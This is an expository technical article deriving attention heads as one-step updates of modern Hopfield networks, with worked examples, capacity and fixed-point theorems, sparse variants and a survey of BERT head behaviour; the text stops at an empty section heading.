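# Attention Heads as One-Step Updates of Modern Hopfield Networks

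## What an attention head and a Hopfield network each compute

An attention head is a basic part of a transformer, the neural network architecture behind current language models. For each word in a text, the head assigns a weight to every word it has access to, takes a weighted average of the information attached to those words, and adds the result to the current word's vector. A Hopfield network is a model of memory from physics that predates the transformer. It stores a set of patterns and, given a damaged copy of one, restores the original by changing the copy to lower an energy function.

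Attention heads and Hopfield networks were developed separately, but *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues, 2020) showed that, with the right energy function, one update of a Hopfield network with continuous values is the attention formula. This suggests that attention heads can be interpreted as memories, though whether that interpretation is useful depends on the details of both.

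### One token through one head

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each. This vector is usually called the residual stream, a term from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021). Every layer reads the stream and adds its output to it. The column vector x_j is token j's residual stream at the point where a head reads it.

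An attention head has four learned matrices. Three turn a token vector into shorter vectors: a query q = W_Q x, a key k = W_K x and a value v = W_V x. To update token i, the head takes the dot product of q_i with the key of each token it can attend to. In a left-to-right model, these are token i and all the tokens before it. The head divides each dot product by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in a query or key, to get a score. The softmax then exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. This gives positive weights p_j that sum to one. The head averages the values with these weights, and the fourth matrix, W_O, maps the average back to the size of the residual stream.

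In an invented example, a head with d_k = 64 processes the text "the cat slept because it", with "it" as the current token. The query for "it" has dot products of 8, 32, 16, 8 and 8 with the five keys. Dividing these by √64 = 8 gives scores of 1, 4, 2, 1 and 1. After the softmax, "cat" has a weight of 0.78, "slept" has 0.11, and the other three tokens have 0.04 each. The head therefore updates the vector of "it" with information mostly from "cat" and a little from the other four tokens.

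*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, gives a tentative reason for dividing by √d_k. When d_k is large, the dot products may grow large and push the softmax into regions where its gradients are tiny, which would hamper training. (If the entries of q and k are independent with mean zero and variance one, their dot product has variance d_k, so its typical size is √d_k.) Without the division, "cat" in the example would outweigh "slept" by a factor of e^16, about nine million, and the head would in effect select one word instead of averaging. Physicists call a factor that multiplies scores like this an inverse temperature, β. Attention sets β = 1/√d_k, though training can still sharpen or flatten the weights by scaling W_Q and W_K.

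Two products of matrices are enough to describe the whole head. The score of tokens i and j before division is q_i^T k_j = x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j, so only the query-key matrix W_QK = W_Q^T W_K counts. Since W_O and W_V act linearly on the average, they also merge into one output-value matrix, W_OV = W_O W_V. The head then computes

p_j = softmax over j of (x_i^T W_QK x_j / √d_k)

x_i ← x_i + W_OV Σ_j p_j x_j

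W_QK determines how much attention a head gives each position, and W_OV determines what information the head moves from those positions. The architecture imposes no relation between the two matrices. The other heads in the same layer run in parallel, each with its own pair of matrices, and each adds its output to the residual stream.

### Hopfield's 1982 network

In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, Hopfield (1982) wanted a memory that one could search by content. His example is a bibliographic reference to a 1941 paper by Kramers and Wannier. A good memory should retrieve the full reference from "& Wannier, (1941)", even if the name is misspelled "Vannier".

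His network has d units, each in one of two states. Hopfield used 0 and 1; most later work uses −1 and +1, as do the formulas here. A pattern to store is a string ξ^μ of d such values, and the current state of the network is another string, s. The connection between units i and j is

T_ij = Σ_μ ξ_i^μ ξ_j^μ, with T_ii = 0.

This rule is called Hebbian, after the psychologist Donald Hebb. It gives pairs of units that agree across the stored patterns a positive connection, and pairs that disagree a negative one. To recall a pattern, the network updates one unit at a time. It computes unit i's input, h_i = Σ_j T_ij s_j, sets s_i to the sign of h_i, and moves on to another unit.

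With a single stored pattern, the input to unit i equals ξ_i times the overlap (the dot product) between the pattern and the state over all the other units. If more than half of the other units are correct, the overlap is positive and the update sets unit i to its correct value, which repairs any error there. With several stored patterns, the input still contains this term, but the other patterns add terms that act as noise.

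The energy function E = −½ Σ_ij T_ij s_i s_j turns this into a general guarantee. Updating one unit changes E by −(change in s_i) × h_i, and because the new s_i has the same sign as h_i, a flip cannot raise the energy. The network has finitely many states, so it must eventually reach a fixed point, a state that no further update changes. The argument requires symmetric connections (T_ij = T_ji) and updates of one unit at a time. Dehghani (2026) points out in *Memory as an Energy Landscape* that when all units update together, the network can alternate between two states forever. The argument also shows only that the network reaches a local minimum of E, which need not be a stored pattern.

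The set of starting states that lead to a given fixed point is its basin of attraction. Hopfield measured basins by simulation. In a network with 30 units and five stored patterns, runs that started within five flipped units of a pattern ended at the nearest pattern more than 90% of the time, but runs that started twelve flipped units away did so only 20% of the time. From random starting states, about 85% of runs ended in stored patterns and 10% in stable states with no obvious meaning. Similar patterns also interfered with one another, so that in a network of 100 units, two patterns that differed in 30 places usually remained separate, but two that differed in only 10 often fused into a single minimum.

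The original Hopfield network's weak point was its capacity. Hopfield found that recall became seriously unreliable at about 0.15d patterns, where d is the number of units. Dehghani credits the more precise figure of 0.138d to later work in statistical mechanics by Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky. That figure applies to random patterns in very large networks, if a few wrong units are acceptable. A network of 1,000 units therefore holds roughly 140 patterns. If every unit has to be right, the number drops to about d/(2 ln d), or 72.

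### Why a steeper energy holds more

Substituting the Hebbian weights into the energy gives, up to a constant, E = −½ Σ_μ (ξ^μ · s)². Each pattern lowers the energy by the square of its overlap with the state. Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, traced the low capacity to that square. It grows too slowly near a stored pattern, so many half-matching patterns together can drown out the one that matches. They replaced it with a general interaction function F:

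E = −Σ_μ F(ξ^μ · s)

and studied F(z) = z^n, where n = 2 is Hopfield's original.

The gain follows from comparing signal with noise. When the network is exactly on a stored pattern, flipping one unit reduces the overlap with that pattern from d to d − 2, which raises the energy by d^n − (d−2)^n, or about 2n d^(n−1). This penalty is the signal, and it holds the unit in place. The noise comes from the other patterns. Because they are random, each overlaps the state by only about √d in either direction, so its term changes by roughly n d^((n−1)/2), with random sign. N such changes partly cancel, and their sum grows like √N. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore √(d^(n−1)/N), apart from a constant, so N can grow as d^(n−1) at a fixed error rate. For 100 units and perfect recall, Krotov and Hopfield's formula gives about 11 patterns at n = 2, 360 at n = 3 and 7,200 at n = 4.

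In their smallest example, three units store four patterns, the lines of the truth table for exclusive or, with −1 for false and +1 for true: (−,−,−), (−,+,+), (+,−,+) and (+,+,−). A correct line's overlaps with the four stored patterns are 3, −1, −1 and −1, and a wrong line's are −3, 1, 1 and 1. At n = 2, right and wrong lines have the same energy because the squares of the overlaps add up to 12 for both. At n = 3, the network completes the table correctly because the cubes add up to 24 for right lines and −24 for wrong ones.

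As n grows, the pattern with the largest overlap increasingly dominates the sum. Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues (2017), in *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity*, took the natural limit, F(z) = e^z. They proved that such a network can store nearly 2^(d/2) random patterns, all of them fixed points with probability approaching one as d grows.

Their theorem also puts a price on error correction. Suppose a cue has a fraction ϱ of its units flipped. Its overlap with the right pattern is then (1 − 2ϱ)d, and recall is in danger if some other stored pattern overlaps the cue by as much. For one random pattern the chance of that is about e^(−I(1−2ϱ)d), where I(x) = ½[(1+x) ln(1+x) + (1−x) ln(1−x)]. With N patterns there are about N² pairs of cue and rival, so the danger vanishes only if N stays below e^(I(1−2ϱ)d/2). With no flipped units, this is just the point at which random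 strings start to repeat. The guarantee shrinks quickly as the cues get worse:

| Share of units flipped in the cue | Number of patterns the theorem allows | At d = 100, for scale |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2^(0.50d) | about 10^15 |
| 10% | 2^(0.27d) | about 10^8 |
| 25% | 2^(0.09d) | about 700 |

Accounts of this result can look contradictory. Ramsauer and colleagues write that at 2^(d/2) patterns "the radius of attraction vanishes". Krotov, Hoover and colleagues (2025), in *Modern Methods in Associative Memory*, credit the same model with large basins, and the abstract of the original paper calls them almost as large as in the standard network. The theorem is compatible with both descriptions, at different loads. A network filled to the limit has no guaranteed room for error, and one filled to a smaller exponential number can repair a fixed share of flipped units. (Strictly, the theorem gives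 a load at which recall works. It does not prove that recall fails above it.)

These numbers assume random patterns, so they may not carry over to attention, because the keys in a real text are not random. The numbers change with the statistics of the patterns. For sparse binary patterns, in which most units are off, *On associative neural networks for sparse patterns with huge capacities* (2026) gives a natural scale of d^n/(log d)^n instead of d^(n−1). Patterns that lie close together can also fuse into a single minimum, as Hopfield found.

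The other caution is that "storing" means different things in different networks. Hopfield's original network compresses all its patterns into one d × d table of connections, but a network with an exponential energy, in its plain form, keeps every pattern in full. A head also has all its keys available, so its capacity can only mean the number of keys a query can distinguish.

### Returning the match, or something linked to it

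Hopfield's network is autoassociative, meaning that it returns a cleaned-up version of the pattern it matched. A heteroassociative memory matches one thing and returns another, as when someone sees a face and recalls a name. *Universal Hopfield Networks* (2022) describes both with a single formula. The memory compares a query with one set of vectors, turns the similarities into weights, and outputs a weighted sum of a second set. It is autoassociative if the two sets are the same and heteroassociative if they differ. With different sets and a softmax for the weights, the formula gives the self-attention of a transformer. *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) describes the keys, which are the first set, as addresses and the values, which are the second, as content.

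Hopfield's 1982 paper already discussed heteroassociation, including older linear networks that map stimuli to paired outputs. He objected that these networks cannot choose between outputs. Given a mixture of 60% of one stimulus and 40% of another, they return the same mixture of the two outputs, which is generally meaningless. His own network is strongly nonlinear, so it would very probably produce the output paired with the first stimulus. An attention head falls between the two, because its softmax gives the best match the most weight but still blends in the rest, and β controls how strongly it favours the best match.

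Hopfield also tried adding connections from each stored pattern to the next, so that the network would go through the patterns in order. It would stay near one pattern for a while and then move to the next, but he could not get sequences longer than four patterns, and the network did not follow even those faithfully. The added connections are not symmetric, so the proof that the energy always falls no longer applies.

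Dehghani calls the equivalence with attention exact when keys and values are both the stored patterns. A trained head has separate matrices for the two, and it writes W_OV x_j, which may look nothing like the key W_K x_j that best matched the query. The output is still a softmax lookup, but it is not guaranteed to lower the energy.

An attention head and a Hopfield network also differ in when they stop. An ordinary Hopfield network runs until its state no longer changes, whereas a head makes one update and the next layer applies different matrices to the result. Krotov and colleagues note that a ten-layer transformer must produce its output after ten steps. Memories in this family can also use a single update, though. To classify handwritten digits in 2016, Krotov and Hopfield fixed 784 units to the pixels of an image and updated ten label units once.

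An attention head and a modern Hopfield network share a formula, but they can differ in which patterns they store, what they return and how many steps they take. Does the shared formula tell us what a trained head does?

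## The log-sum-exp energy and the update that matches attention

Demircigil and colleagues defined their exponential energy for strings of −1s and +1s, but queries and keys are vectors of real numbers. Over real vectors, this energy has no minimum for the state to settle in, because it keeps falling as the state vector gets longer. This doesn't happen with binary strings, because a string of d units always has Euclidean length √d.

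Ramsauer and colleagues made two changes. They took the logarithm of the sum of exponentials, and they added a term that penalises long states. For stored patterns m_1, …, m_N and a state that is now written ξ, the result is

E(ξ) = −(1/β) log Σ_j exp(β m_j^T ξ) + ½ ξ^T ξ + C

where C = (1/β) log N + ½M² and M is the length of the longest pattern. C does not depend on ξ, so it has no effect on the update.

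### What each term does

The first term contains the log-sum-exp function, a smooth approximation to the maximum. For any numbers z_1, …, z_N, the value of (1/β) log Σ_j exp(β z_j) lies between the largest z_j and the largest z_j plus (log N)/β. The first term is therefore roughly minus the largest dot product between the state and any pattern, so it is lower when the state resembles one of the patterns. The approximation improves as β grows.

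The second term pulls the state towards the origin. With a single stored pattern m, the energy is −m^T ξ + ½ ξ^T ξ plus a constant, and the coefficient of ½ puts its minimum exactly at ξ = m. Without the second term, the state could lower the energy without limit by getting longer in the direction of m.

At β = 1, the new energy ranks binary states in the same order as the old one, because the logarithm preserves order and the second term is constant across states with the same norm. But the logarithm changes the slope. In the derivative of log Σ_j exp(β m_j^T ξ), each exponential is divided by the sum of all the exponentials, as in a softmax.

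The constant C ensures that the energy is never negative. E(ξ) is at least half the squared distance between the state and the pattern with which it has the largest dot product, so a state with energy close to zero must be close to a pattern. For any state that is a weighted average of the patterns, the energy is at most 2M².

If all patterns have the same length, the energy also has a simple picture. Ramsauer and colleagues rewrite it as

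E(ξ) = −(1/β) log [ (1/N) Σ_j exp(−½β ‖m_j − ξ‖²) ]

The expression in brackets is an average of N bell-shaped bumps, one centred on each pattern, with width 1/√β. When β is large, the bumps are narrow and every pattern has its own valley in the energy. As β decreases, the bumps widen and merge, leaving one broad valley. Longer patterns have taller bumps, so a long pattern can attract a state that is closer to a shorter one.

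*Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (Santos, Niculae and colleagues, 2024) groups the terms differently. One term pushes the state away from the mean of the patterns and towards a single pattern, while the other keeps it near the mean. The parameter β determines which term dominates.

### Two ways to derive the update

The first derivation uses Yuille and Rangarajan's concave-convex procedure, a method for minimising the sum of a concave function (one that curves downwards) and a convex function (one that curves upwards). In this energy, the negative log-sum-exp term is concave and ½ ξ^T ξ is convex.

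Suppose the current state is ξ_t. The gradient of the log-sum-exp function at that point is Σ_j p_j m_j, where

p_j = softmax over j of (β m_j^T ξ_t)

The procedure replaces the concave term with its tangent at ξ_t. A concave function never rises above its tangents, so this gives an upper bound on the energy:

E(ξ) ≤ ½ ξ^T ξ − ξ^T Σ_j p_j m_j + constant

The bound equals the energy at ξ = ξ_t. It is also a simple quadratic bowl, with its lowest point where the gradient ξ − Σ_j p_j m_j is zero. Moving the state to the bottom of the bowl gives the update

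ξ_new = Σ_j p_j m_j

This also proves that the energy falls. The bowl equals the energy at the old state and is never below the energy anywhere else. Completing the square shows that the bowl drops by exactly ½‖ξ_new − ξ_t‖² from the old state to the new one, so the energy drops by at least that much. Hopfield's 1982 proof required updating one unit at a time, but this proof holds when every entry of the state changes at once.

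The second derivation is shorter. The gradient of the energy is ∇E = ξ − Σ_j p_j m_j, so a gradient step of size γ gives

ξ − γ∇E = (1 − γ) ξ + γ Σ_j p_j m_j

and at γ = 1 the old state cancels out. *Entropy Rectifying Guidance for Diffusion and Flow Models* (2025) presents the update in this form. A gradient step of size one can easily overshoot on an arbitrary function. The bowl rules that out here, since any step size between 0 and 2 ends at a lower point of the bowl, and γ = 1 goes straight to the bottom.

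The Hopfield update replaces the state, whereas a transformer head adds its output to the residual stream. The additive update corresponds to an energy with only the log-sum-exp term, for which a gradient step of size one gives ξ + Σ_j p_j m_j. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) starts from an energy of this kind and treats each transformer sublayer as a single gradient step, rather than one of many updates toward a fixed point. Without the quadratic term, however, the energy has no lower bound, and repeating the step can increase the state's norm without limit.

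What happens if the original update is repeated? Ramsauer and colleagues prove that, for any patterns and any positive β, the energy converges to its value at a stationary point, a state where the gradient is zero. Since the gradient is ξ − Σ_j p_j m_j, the stationary points are exactly the fixed points of the update. The steps shrink towards zero, and the state itself converges if there are only finitely many stationary points at that energy. (The original convergence proof for the concave-convex procedure was not fully rigorous, so they rely on a later analysis by Sriperumbudur and Lanckriet.)

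The theorem allows the stationary point to be a local minimum or a saddle point, so *Entropy Rectifying Guidance for Diffusion and Flow Models* overstates the result when it describes the rule as converging to the global minima of the energy. Always reaching the global minimum would also be bad for a memory, because the network would end in the same state regardless of the cue.

### A worked example

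In this example, the patterns are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the initial state is (0.8, 0.3). Its dot products with the patterns are 0.8, 0.3 and −0.8. The table shows the update at two values of β and omits the constant C from the energies.

| | β = 4 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on the three patterns | 0.880, 0.119, 0.001 | 0.553, 0.335, 0.112 |
| State after one update | (0.88, 0.12) | (0.44, 0.34) |
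| Energy before the update | −0.467 | −1.027 |
| Energy after the update | −0.497 | −1.126 |
| Where repeated updates end | (0.98, 0.02) | (0, 0.44) |

At β = 4, the update moves the state towards (1, 0), the pattern it most resembled. The energy falls by 0.030, more than the minimum drop of 0.019 guaranteed by the bowl argument. Further updates converge to a fixed point at about (0.98, 0.02). It is not exactly at the pattern because the softmax always gives the other two patterns some weight.

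This valley has an energy of −0.505, slightly higher than the −0.510 at another fixed point near (0, 0.96). The state goes to the shallower valley because it started on that side.

At β = 1, one update blends the patterns into (0.44, 0.34), which is not close to any of them but still has a positive first coordinate, as the cue did. With more updates, every starting state converges to (0, 0.44), so the final state doesn't depend on the cue.

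### Keys for patterns, a query for the state

To get attention, take the keys as the stored patterns and a query as the state. For token i, that means m_j = k_j = W_K x_j and ξ = q_i = W_Q x_i, with β = 1/√d_k. The energy becomes, up to constants,

E(q_i) = −(1/β) log Σ_j exp(β x_i^T W_QK x_j) + ½ x_i^T W_Q^T W_Q x_i

The weights in the update are then exactly the head's attention weights. The sum in the energy runs over the tokens that token i can attend to, so in a left-to-right model each token has its own set of stored patterns and its own energy. A new text produces new keys and therefore a new memory, and the matrices W_Q and W_K only determine how the head builds it.

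The match is less complete for the output. The Hopfield update returns an average of keys,

q_new = Σ_j p_j k_j = W_K Σ_j p_j x_j

while a head averages values. Ramsauer and colleagues close this gap in two steps. First, they multiply the result of the update by a further matrix W_V, which turns each key into a value. For column vectors, the value of token j is then W_V W_K x_j (the paper uses row vectors, so its product is W_K W_V). Up to this point, the head's output is a linear function of the pattern that the network retrieved, and the memory interpretation holds without qualification.

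After the formula, "Hopfield Networks is All You Need" replaces the product W_K W_V with a free W_V, because a transformer learns its value matrix separately. The value is now W_V x_j, as in an ordinary head. With the product, two tokens with the same key must also have the same value, since the value is computed from the key. With a free W_V, their values can differ if their residual streams do. The energy therefore still determines the attention weights, but it no longer determines the head's output.

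For this reason, statements of the equivalence usually include a condition. Santos and colleagues say that the update matches a transformer layer with one attention head and identity projection matrices, so the queries, keys and values are the token vectors themselves. *Entropy Rectifying Guidance for Diffusion and Flow Models* calls the result attention "up to a linear transformation".

### Three kinds of fixed point

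A network can only retrieve a pattern if it has a fixed point nearby. Whether it does depends on how strongly the update pulls neighbouring states together. If the state moves by a small amount, the output of the update moves by that amount times the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the update. For this network,

Jacobian = β × covariance of the patterns under the weights p_j

If the patterns that receive weight vary little, the Jacobian is small and the update sends neighbouring states to almost the same place. If the update shrinks all distances within a region and keeps states inside it, the region contains exactly one fixed point, and repeated updates converge to it. Ramsauer and colleagues identify three situations in which the variation is small.

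In one case, all the patterns are close together. Let R be the largest distance between a pattern and the mean of all patterns. If βR² < 1, the network has a single fixed point and converges to it from any starting state. When the mean is also close to the origin, the weights at the fixed point are nearly uniform and the fixed point is near the mean. In the worked example, R² is 1.11, so the condition guarantees a single fixed point for β below 0.9. There is still only one at β = 1, which is possible because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

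Another possibility is that one pattern has almost all of the weight, which leaves nothing to vary. This requires the pattern to stand apart from the others. The relevant measure is its separation,

Δ_i = m_i^T m_i − max over j ≠ i of m_i^T m_j

which is the pattern's dot product with itself minus its largest dot product with any other pattern. If

Δ_i ≥ 2/(βN) + (1/β) log(2(N − 1)NβM²)

then the pattern has its own fixed point within a distance of 1/(βNM), and every state within that distance converges to it. This is what Ramsauer and colleagues mean by a stored pattern: a sphere around the pattern contains one fixed point, every state in the sphere converges to it, and the spheres of different patterns do not overlap.

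The condition is stricter than necessary in the worked example. At β = 4, it requires a separation of 1.13, but each pattern has its own fixed point with a separation of only 1. The guaranteed sphere is also small, with a radius of 0.08. The starting state (0.8, 0.3) was outside it, 0.36 from (1, 0), and still reached the right valley.

The remaining case is a group of similar patterns that is far from all the others. If the distances within the group are small enough (βR² < 1, with R now measured from the group's own mean) and that mean is well separated from the other patterns, the group shares one fixed point near its mean. This fixed point is called a metastable state, but it isn't temporary under this update, and states that start near it converge to it.

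Suppose the patterns in the example are instead (1, 0.2), (1, −0.2) and (−1, 0), with β still 4, and the state starts at the first pattern. One update moves it to about (1.00, 0.03) and a second to (1.00, 0.005). The network has lost the difference between the first two patterns, even though the cue matched one of them exactly. For this pair R² is 0.04, so βR² reaches 1 at β = 25. Above that value, the shared energy minimum splits in two, and the network can retrieve the patterns separately.

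A network's fixed points depend on β only through the product of β and the squared lengths of the patterns, so doubling the lengths has the same effect as multiplying β by four. Training can therefore move a head from one regime to another by scaling W_Q and W_K, even though the head's β is fixed. Ramsauer and colleagues used the three cases to sort the heads of BERT, a 2018 language model, by how many tokens they average over.

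### What retrieval in one update requires

A head updates once, so convergence after many updates is of limited use to it. Ramsauer and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem about the first step. Let m_i* be the fixed point near pattern m_i, and let r be the distance from m_i to either the state or the fixed point, whichever is larger. One update multiplies the distance between the state and the fixed point by at most

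2βN(N − 1)M² exp(−β(Δ_i − 2rM))

For fixed N, M and r, this factor shrinks exponentially as the separation Δ_i grows, so a single update brings the state arbitrarily close to the fixed point if Δ_i is large enough.

How large is sufficiently large? A simpler bound from the same paper makes this easy to work out. Let c be the lead of the best pattern, meaning its dot product with the state minus the second-best dot product. Each rival then has a softmax weight of at most exp(−βc), and all N − 1 rivals together have at most (N − 1) exp(−βc). Moving a unit of weight from one pattern to another shifts the average by at most 2M. The distance between the output and the best pattern is therefore at most

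2(N − 1) exp(−βc) M

A head with d_k = 64 has β = 1/8. If it attends to 512 tokens and its query is identical to one of the keys, the easiest possible cue, then c = Δ. Guaranteeing an error below 1% of the longest key's length requires 2 × 511 × exp(−Δ/8) < 0.01, so Δ must exceed 8 × log(102,200), or about 92.

For comparison, suppose the entries of the keys were independent, with mean zero and variance one. A key's dot product with itself would be around 64. Its dot products with the other 511 keys would typically be around 8 in size, and the largest would be about 24. The separation would be about 40, less than half of what the bound requires. At 40, the bound allows an error of up to seven times the length of the longest key, so it guarantees nothing.

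The bound is pessimistic because it assumes every rival is as close as the nearest one. For these random keys, the correct key would get a weight of about 0.78 and the error would be roughly 22% of the key's length, so the update would return a recognisable but imperfect copy. Keys one and a half times as long would have a separation of about 92, because separation grows with the square of length.

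An imperfect cue increases the separation needed for accurate retrieval. Ramsauer and colleagues give a version of the bound that applies when both the state and the fixed point are within 1/(2βM) of the pattern. For keys of length 8, that distance is 0.5, and the separation needed for a 1% error rises from 92 to about 100.

Applying any of these results to a trained head raises two difficulties. The theorems about Δ assume that the state is a slightly damaged copy of a stored pattern, as in Hopfield's original problem. A query is not a damaged key. It comes from a different matrix, usually applied to a different token, and it may be nowhere near any key. The bound in terms of c avoids this problem, because it holds for any query, however far it is from the keys. In our 512-token head, the best key would need to lead by 92 before the division by √d_k, or by 11.5 after it. (In the invented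 sentence about the cat, "cat" led by 2 after the division and got a weight of 0.78.)

The other difficulty is that two heads can behave identically on every text and still have different energies and different key separations Δ. For any invertible matrix A, replacing W_Q with A W_Q and W_K with (A^−1)^T W_K leaves the product W_Q^T W_K unchanged, so every attention weight and every output stays the same. But it can change the lengths of the keys, their separations and the term ½ q^T q in the energy. The lead c stays the same, so it is the safer quantity to measure.

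### How many patterns fit

The capacity theorem concerns random patterns, spread uniformly over a sphere of radius K√(d − 1) in d dimensions. Choose an acceptable probability of failure, η. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that with probability 1 − η the network can store at least

N = √η · c^((d−1)/4)

patterns, where c is now a constant that solves the equation a + log c = b/c, with

a = (2/(d − 1)) · (1 + log(2βK²η(d − 1))) and b = 2βK²/5

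The theorem also requires c to be large enough for the formula to give at least two patterns.

The guaranteed number of patterns grows exponentially with d, but it can still be small. The paper's examples use β = 1 and η = 0.001. With K = 3 and d = 20, c is about 3.15 and the formula guarantees 7 patterns. With K = 1 and d = 75, c is about 1.37 and the formula guarantees 11. Raising d from 20 to 64 with K = 3 increases the guarantee to about 1.7 million.

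That last figure assumes β = 1, but a head with 64-dimensional keys has β = 1/8. If the key entries have variance one, so that K is about 1, the formula gives less than one pattern, and the theorem guarantees nothing because its requirement isn't met. To guarantee 512 patterns at the same probability of failure, the keys would have to be nearly five times as long. The head could still work with shorter keys, because the theorem gives only a lower bound on capacity. But a claim of exponential capacity depends on the keys' length as well as their dimension.

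A companion theorem, for patterns placed deliberately on the sphere, has a more serious problem. It gives a capacity of 4^(d−1) for β = 1 and a radius of 2√(d − 1). The proof needs that many points with an angle of at least 90 degrees between any two, but no more than 2d such points exist in d dimensions. Santos and colleagues use a condition that needs angles of only 60 degrees and obtain a much lower rate for placed patterns, (2/√3)^d, which is still exponential but has a base of about 1.15 instead of 4. The error does not affect the theorem for random patterns, which uses separate results about the smallest angle between random points.

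### Updates that give some patterns no weight

Retrieval is approximate because of the softmax, which other functions can replace. Given scores θ_j, the softmax weights p_j maximise the average score Σ_j p_j θ_j plus the Shannon entropy of the weights, which is higher when they are more spread out. Santos and colleagues substitute other entropies into this optimisation problem and derive an energy and an update for each, again using the concave-convex procedure. Several of these entropies give sparse weights, with many patterns weighted exactly zero.

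A well-known case is sparsemax, which chooses the non-negative weights summing to one that are closest to the scores. If the highest score leads the second-highest by at least 1, sparsemax gives the highest-scoring pattern all the weight. In the three-pattern example at β = 4, the scores after multiplying by β are 3.2, 1.2 and −3.2. The lead is 2, so one update goes exactly to (1, 0), whereas the softmax update reached (0.88, 0.12). At β = 1 the lead is 0.5, so sparsemax gives weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0, and the update blends only the first two patterns.

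This greatly lowers the separation needed for retrieval. Under sparsemax, a pattern that is not a weighted average of the others is an exact fixed point if and only if its separation is at least 1/β. In the head with β = 1/8, this threshold is 8, compared with 92 for a 1% error under softmax. The sparsemax threshold does not depend on the number of patterns. If all patterns have length M and the cue is off by up to ε, the required separation becomes 1/β + 2Mε, which is 16 for keys of length 8 and a cue half a unit away.

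*Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (Santos, Niculae and colleagues, 2024) extends this to a family of energies, each the difference of two convex functions. One function determines how scores become weights, and the other determines what happens to the weighted average afterwards. Choosing ½ ξ^T ξ for the second leaves the average unchanged, as in all the updates above. Other choices rescale it, and one of them gives layer normalisation, which transformers also use. The family includes Hopfield's binary network, the polynomial energies of Krotov and Hopfield, and versions that retrieve a set of k patterns instead of one.

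These sparse functions can replace the softmax in a transformer, but a standard attention head uses softmax. Softmax weights are always positive, so the head's weighted average of the keys can come close to a single key but can equal it only if the weighted average of the other keys is also that key.

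## The view that heads retrieve stored patterns

Ramsauer and colleagues treat the correspondence as a description of what trained heads do. In their account, the text the model is processing is the memory, with one stored pattern per token, and the query is the cue. The type of fixed point near the query then indicates whether the head returns one token, averages a cluster of similar tokens, or averages the whole text.

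This view is attractive partly because it makes attention weights easier to interpret. A single head on a 512-token text has 512 × 512 of them, and the theory sorts them into a few types of behaviour. It also predicts that a head that averages the whole text should work equally well without queries, which can be tested.

Ramsauer and colleagues also used this view to design a classifier that infers a person's immune status from a set of about 300,000 immune receptor sequences, of which only a few may be informative. In one layer, a learned query searches the whole set at once. They report that the classifier had a higher average accuracy score than any competing method on all four types of dataset they tried. However, they built and trained that layer to search, so we can't infer from its success whether heads in a language model do the same thing.

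### Counting the tokens behind an average

To find out how trained heads behave, Ramsauer and colleagues surveyed pre-trained versions of BERT, which learns to fill in masked words and can attend to tokens on both sides. For every head and token, they computed k, the smallest number of softmax weights that add up to at least 0.90. In the invented sentence about the cat, the two largest weights, 0.78 for "cat" and 0.11 for "slept", add up to only 0.89, so k is 3.

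Each head has a distribution of k over many texts, and the median of that distribution determines its class. The thresholds are fractions of the text length N (1/2, 1/8 and 1/32). For a text of 512 tokens, they work out as follows:

| Class | Median k | Hopfield interpretation | Where it is common in BERT's 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | above 256 | very large metastable state, or an average of everything | lower layers, especially the first |
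| II | 65 to 256 | large metastable state | layers 3 to 5 |
| III | 17 to 64 | medium metastable state | layers 10 to 12 |
| IV | 16 or fewer | small metastable state, or a single pattern | layers 6 to 8 |

These four classes don't match the three kinds of fixed point. Ramsauer and colleagues treat every fixed point as a metastable state of some size, with the global average and the single pattern as the two extremes, because neighbouring cases have similar dynamics. For instance, retrieval converges in one update for a small cluster, just as it does for a single pattern.

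As a result, a head can belong to class IV without retrieving one particular stored pattern. For example, a head that divides its attention equally among 17 tokens has a k of 16, which puts it in class IV. Only k = 1 guarantees that one token dominates, and even then the other tokens can hold up to 10% of the weight, which can move the average of the keys by as much as a fifth of the longest key's length. By this count, most heads average over several tokens. In a summary on their university's website, Ramsauer and colleagues write that transformers "prefer operating in higher energy minima, which are metastable states".

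They also tested whether the averaging heads depend on their queries. They set β to zero in one layer at a time, which gives every token the same weight, and measured the model's perplexity (how badly it predicts the masked words) on about 500 sequences. Perplexity hardly changed when they did this in the first layer, but it rose much more when they did it in the last layers. This is good evidence that k reflects something about what a head does, at least when k is high.

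### From averaging to selection during training

Ramsauer and colleagues also tracked k while training BERT-small, which has 12 layers of four heads each, for 1.45 million steps. The heads stayed in class I for about the first 9,000 steps. The loss then fell sharply, and heads in the middle layers switched to small values of k between about 9,000 and 10,000 steps. Most heads moved to class II or IV and then stopped changing, but heads in the last layers kept learning and drifted towards class III.

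We can explain the early averaging without a theory of memory. Randomly initialised matrices usually produce scores close to zero, and the softmax of nearly equal scores is nearly uniform. The sudden change is more interesting because it coincides with the drop in loss, which suggests that selective attention helps with the task. But we can't tell from the timing alone whether the switch caused the drop or both followed from some other change in the network.

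The heads in the last layers seem to matter most, because they keep learning longest and uniform averages replace them poorly. Ramsauer and colleagues hypothesise that these heads collect information that lower layers produced. That is plausible, but neither result shows what the heads collect.

The theory also suggests why training might not push heads towards perfect retrieval. Training changes W_Q and W_K through the derivatives of the softmax, and the derivative of a weight p_j with respect to its own score (with β included) is p_j(1 − p_j). This is 0.25 if two tokens share the weight equally but only 0.01 if one token has 99% of it. A head that retrieves one token almost perfectly therefore gets very little signal about where else it could attend. The derivative is also small, at 0.002 per token, if 512 tokens share the weight equally. Ramsauer and colleagues likewise find that gradients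 are largest for metastable states and vanish near a single stored pattern.

Layer normalisation, which rescales token vectors to a standard size, also affects which regime a head is in, because it controls the length of the keys and the position of their mean. When Ramsauer and colleagues switched it off, they couldn't stabilise training. This result fits their theory but is weak evidence for it, because removing normalisation changes much more in a transformer than the fixed points of its heads.

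### Replacing first-layer heads with Gaussian averages

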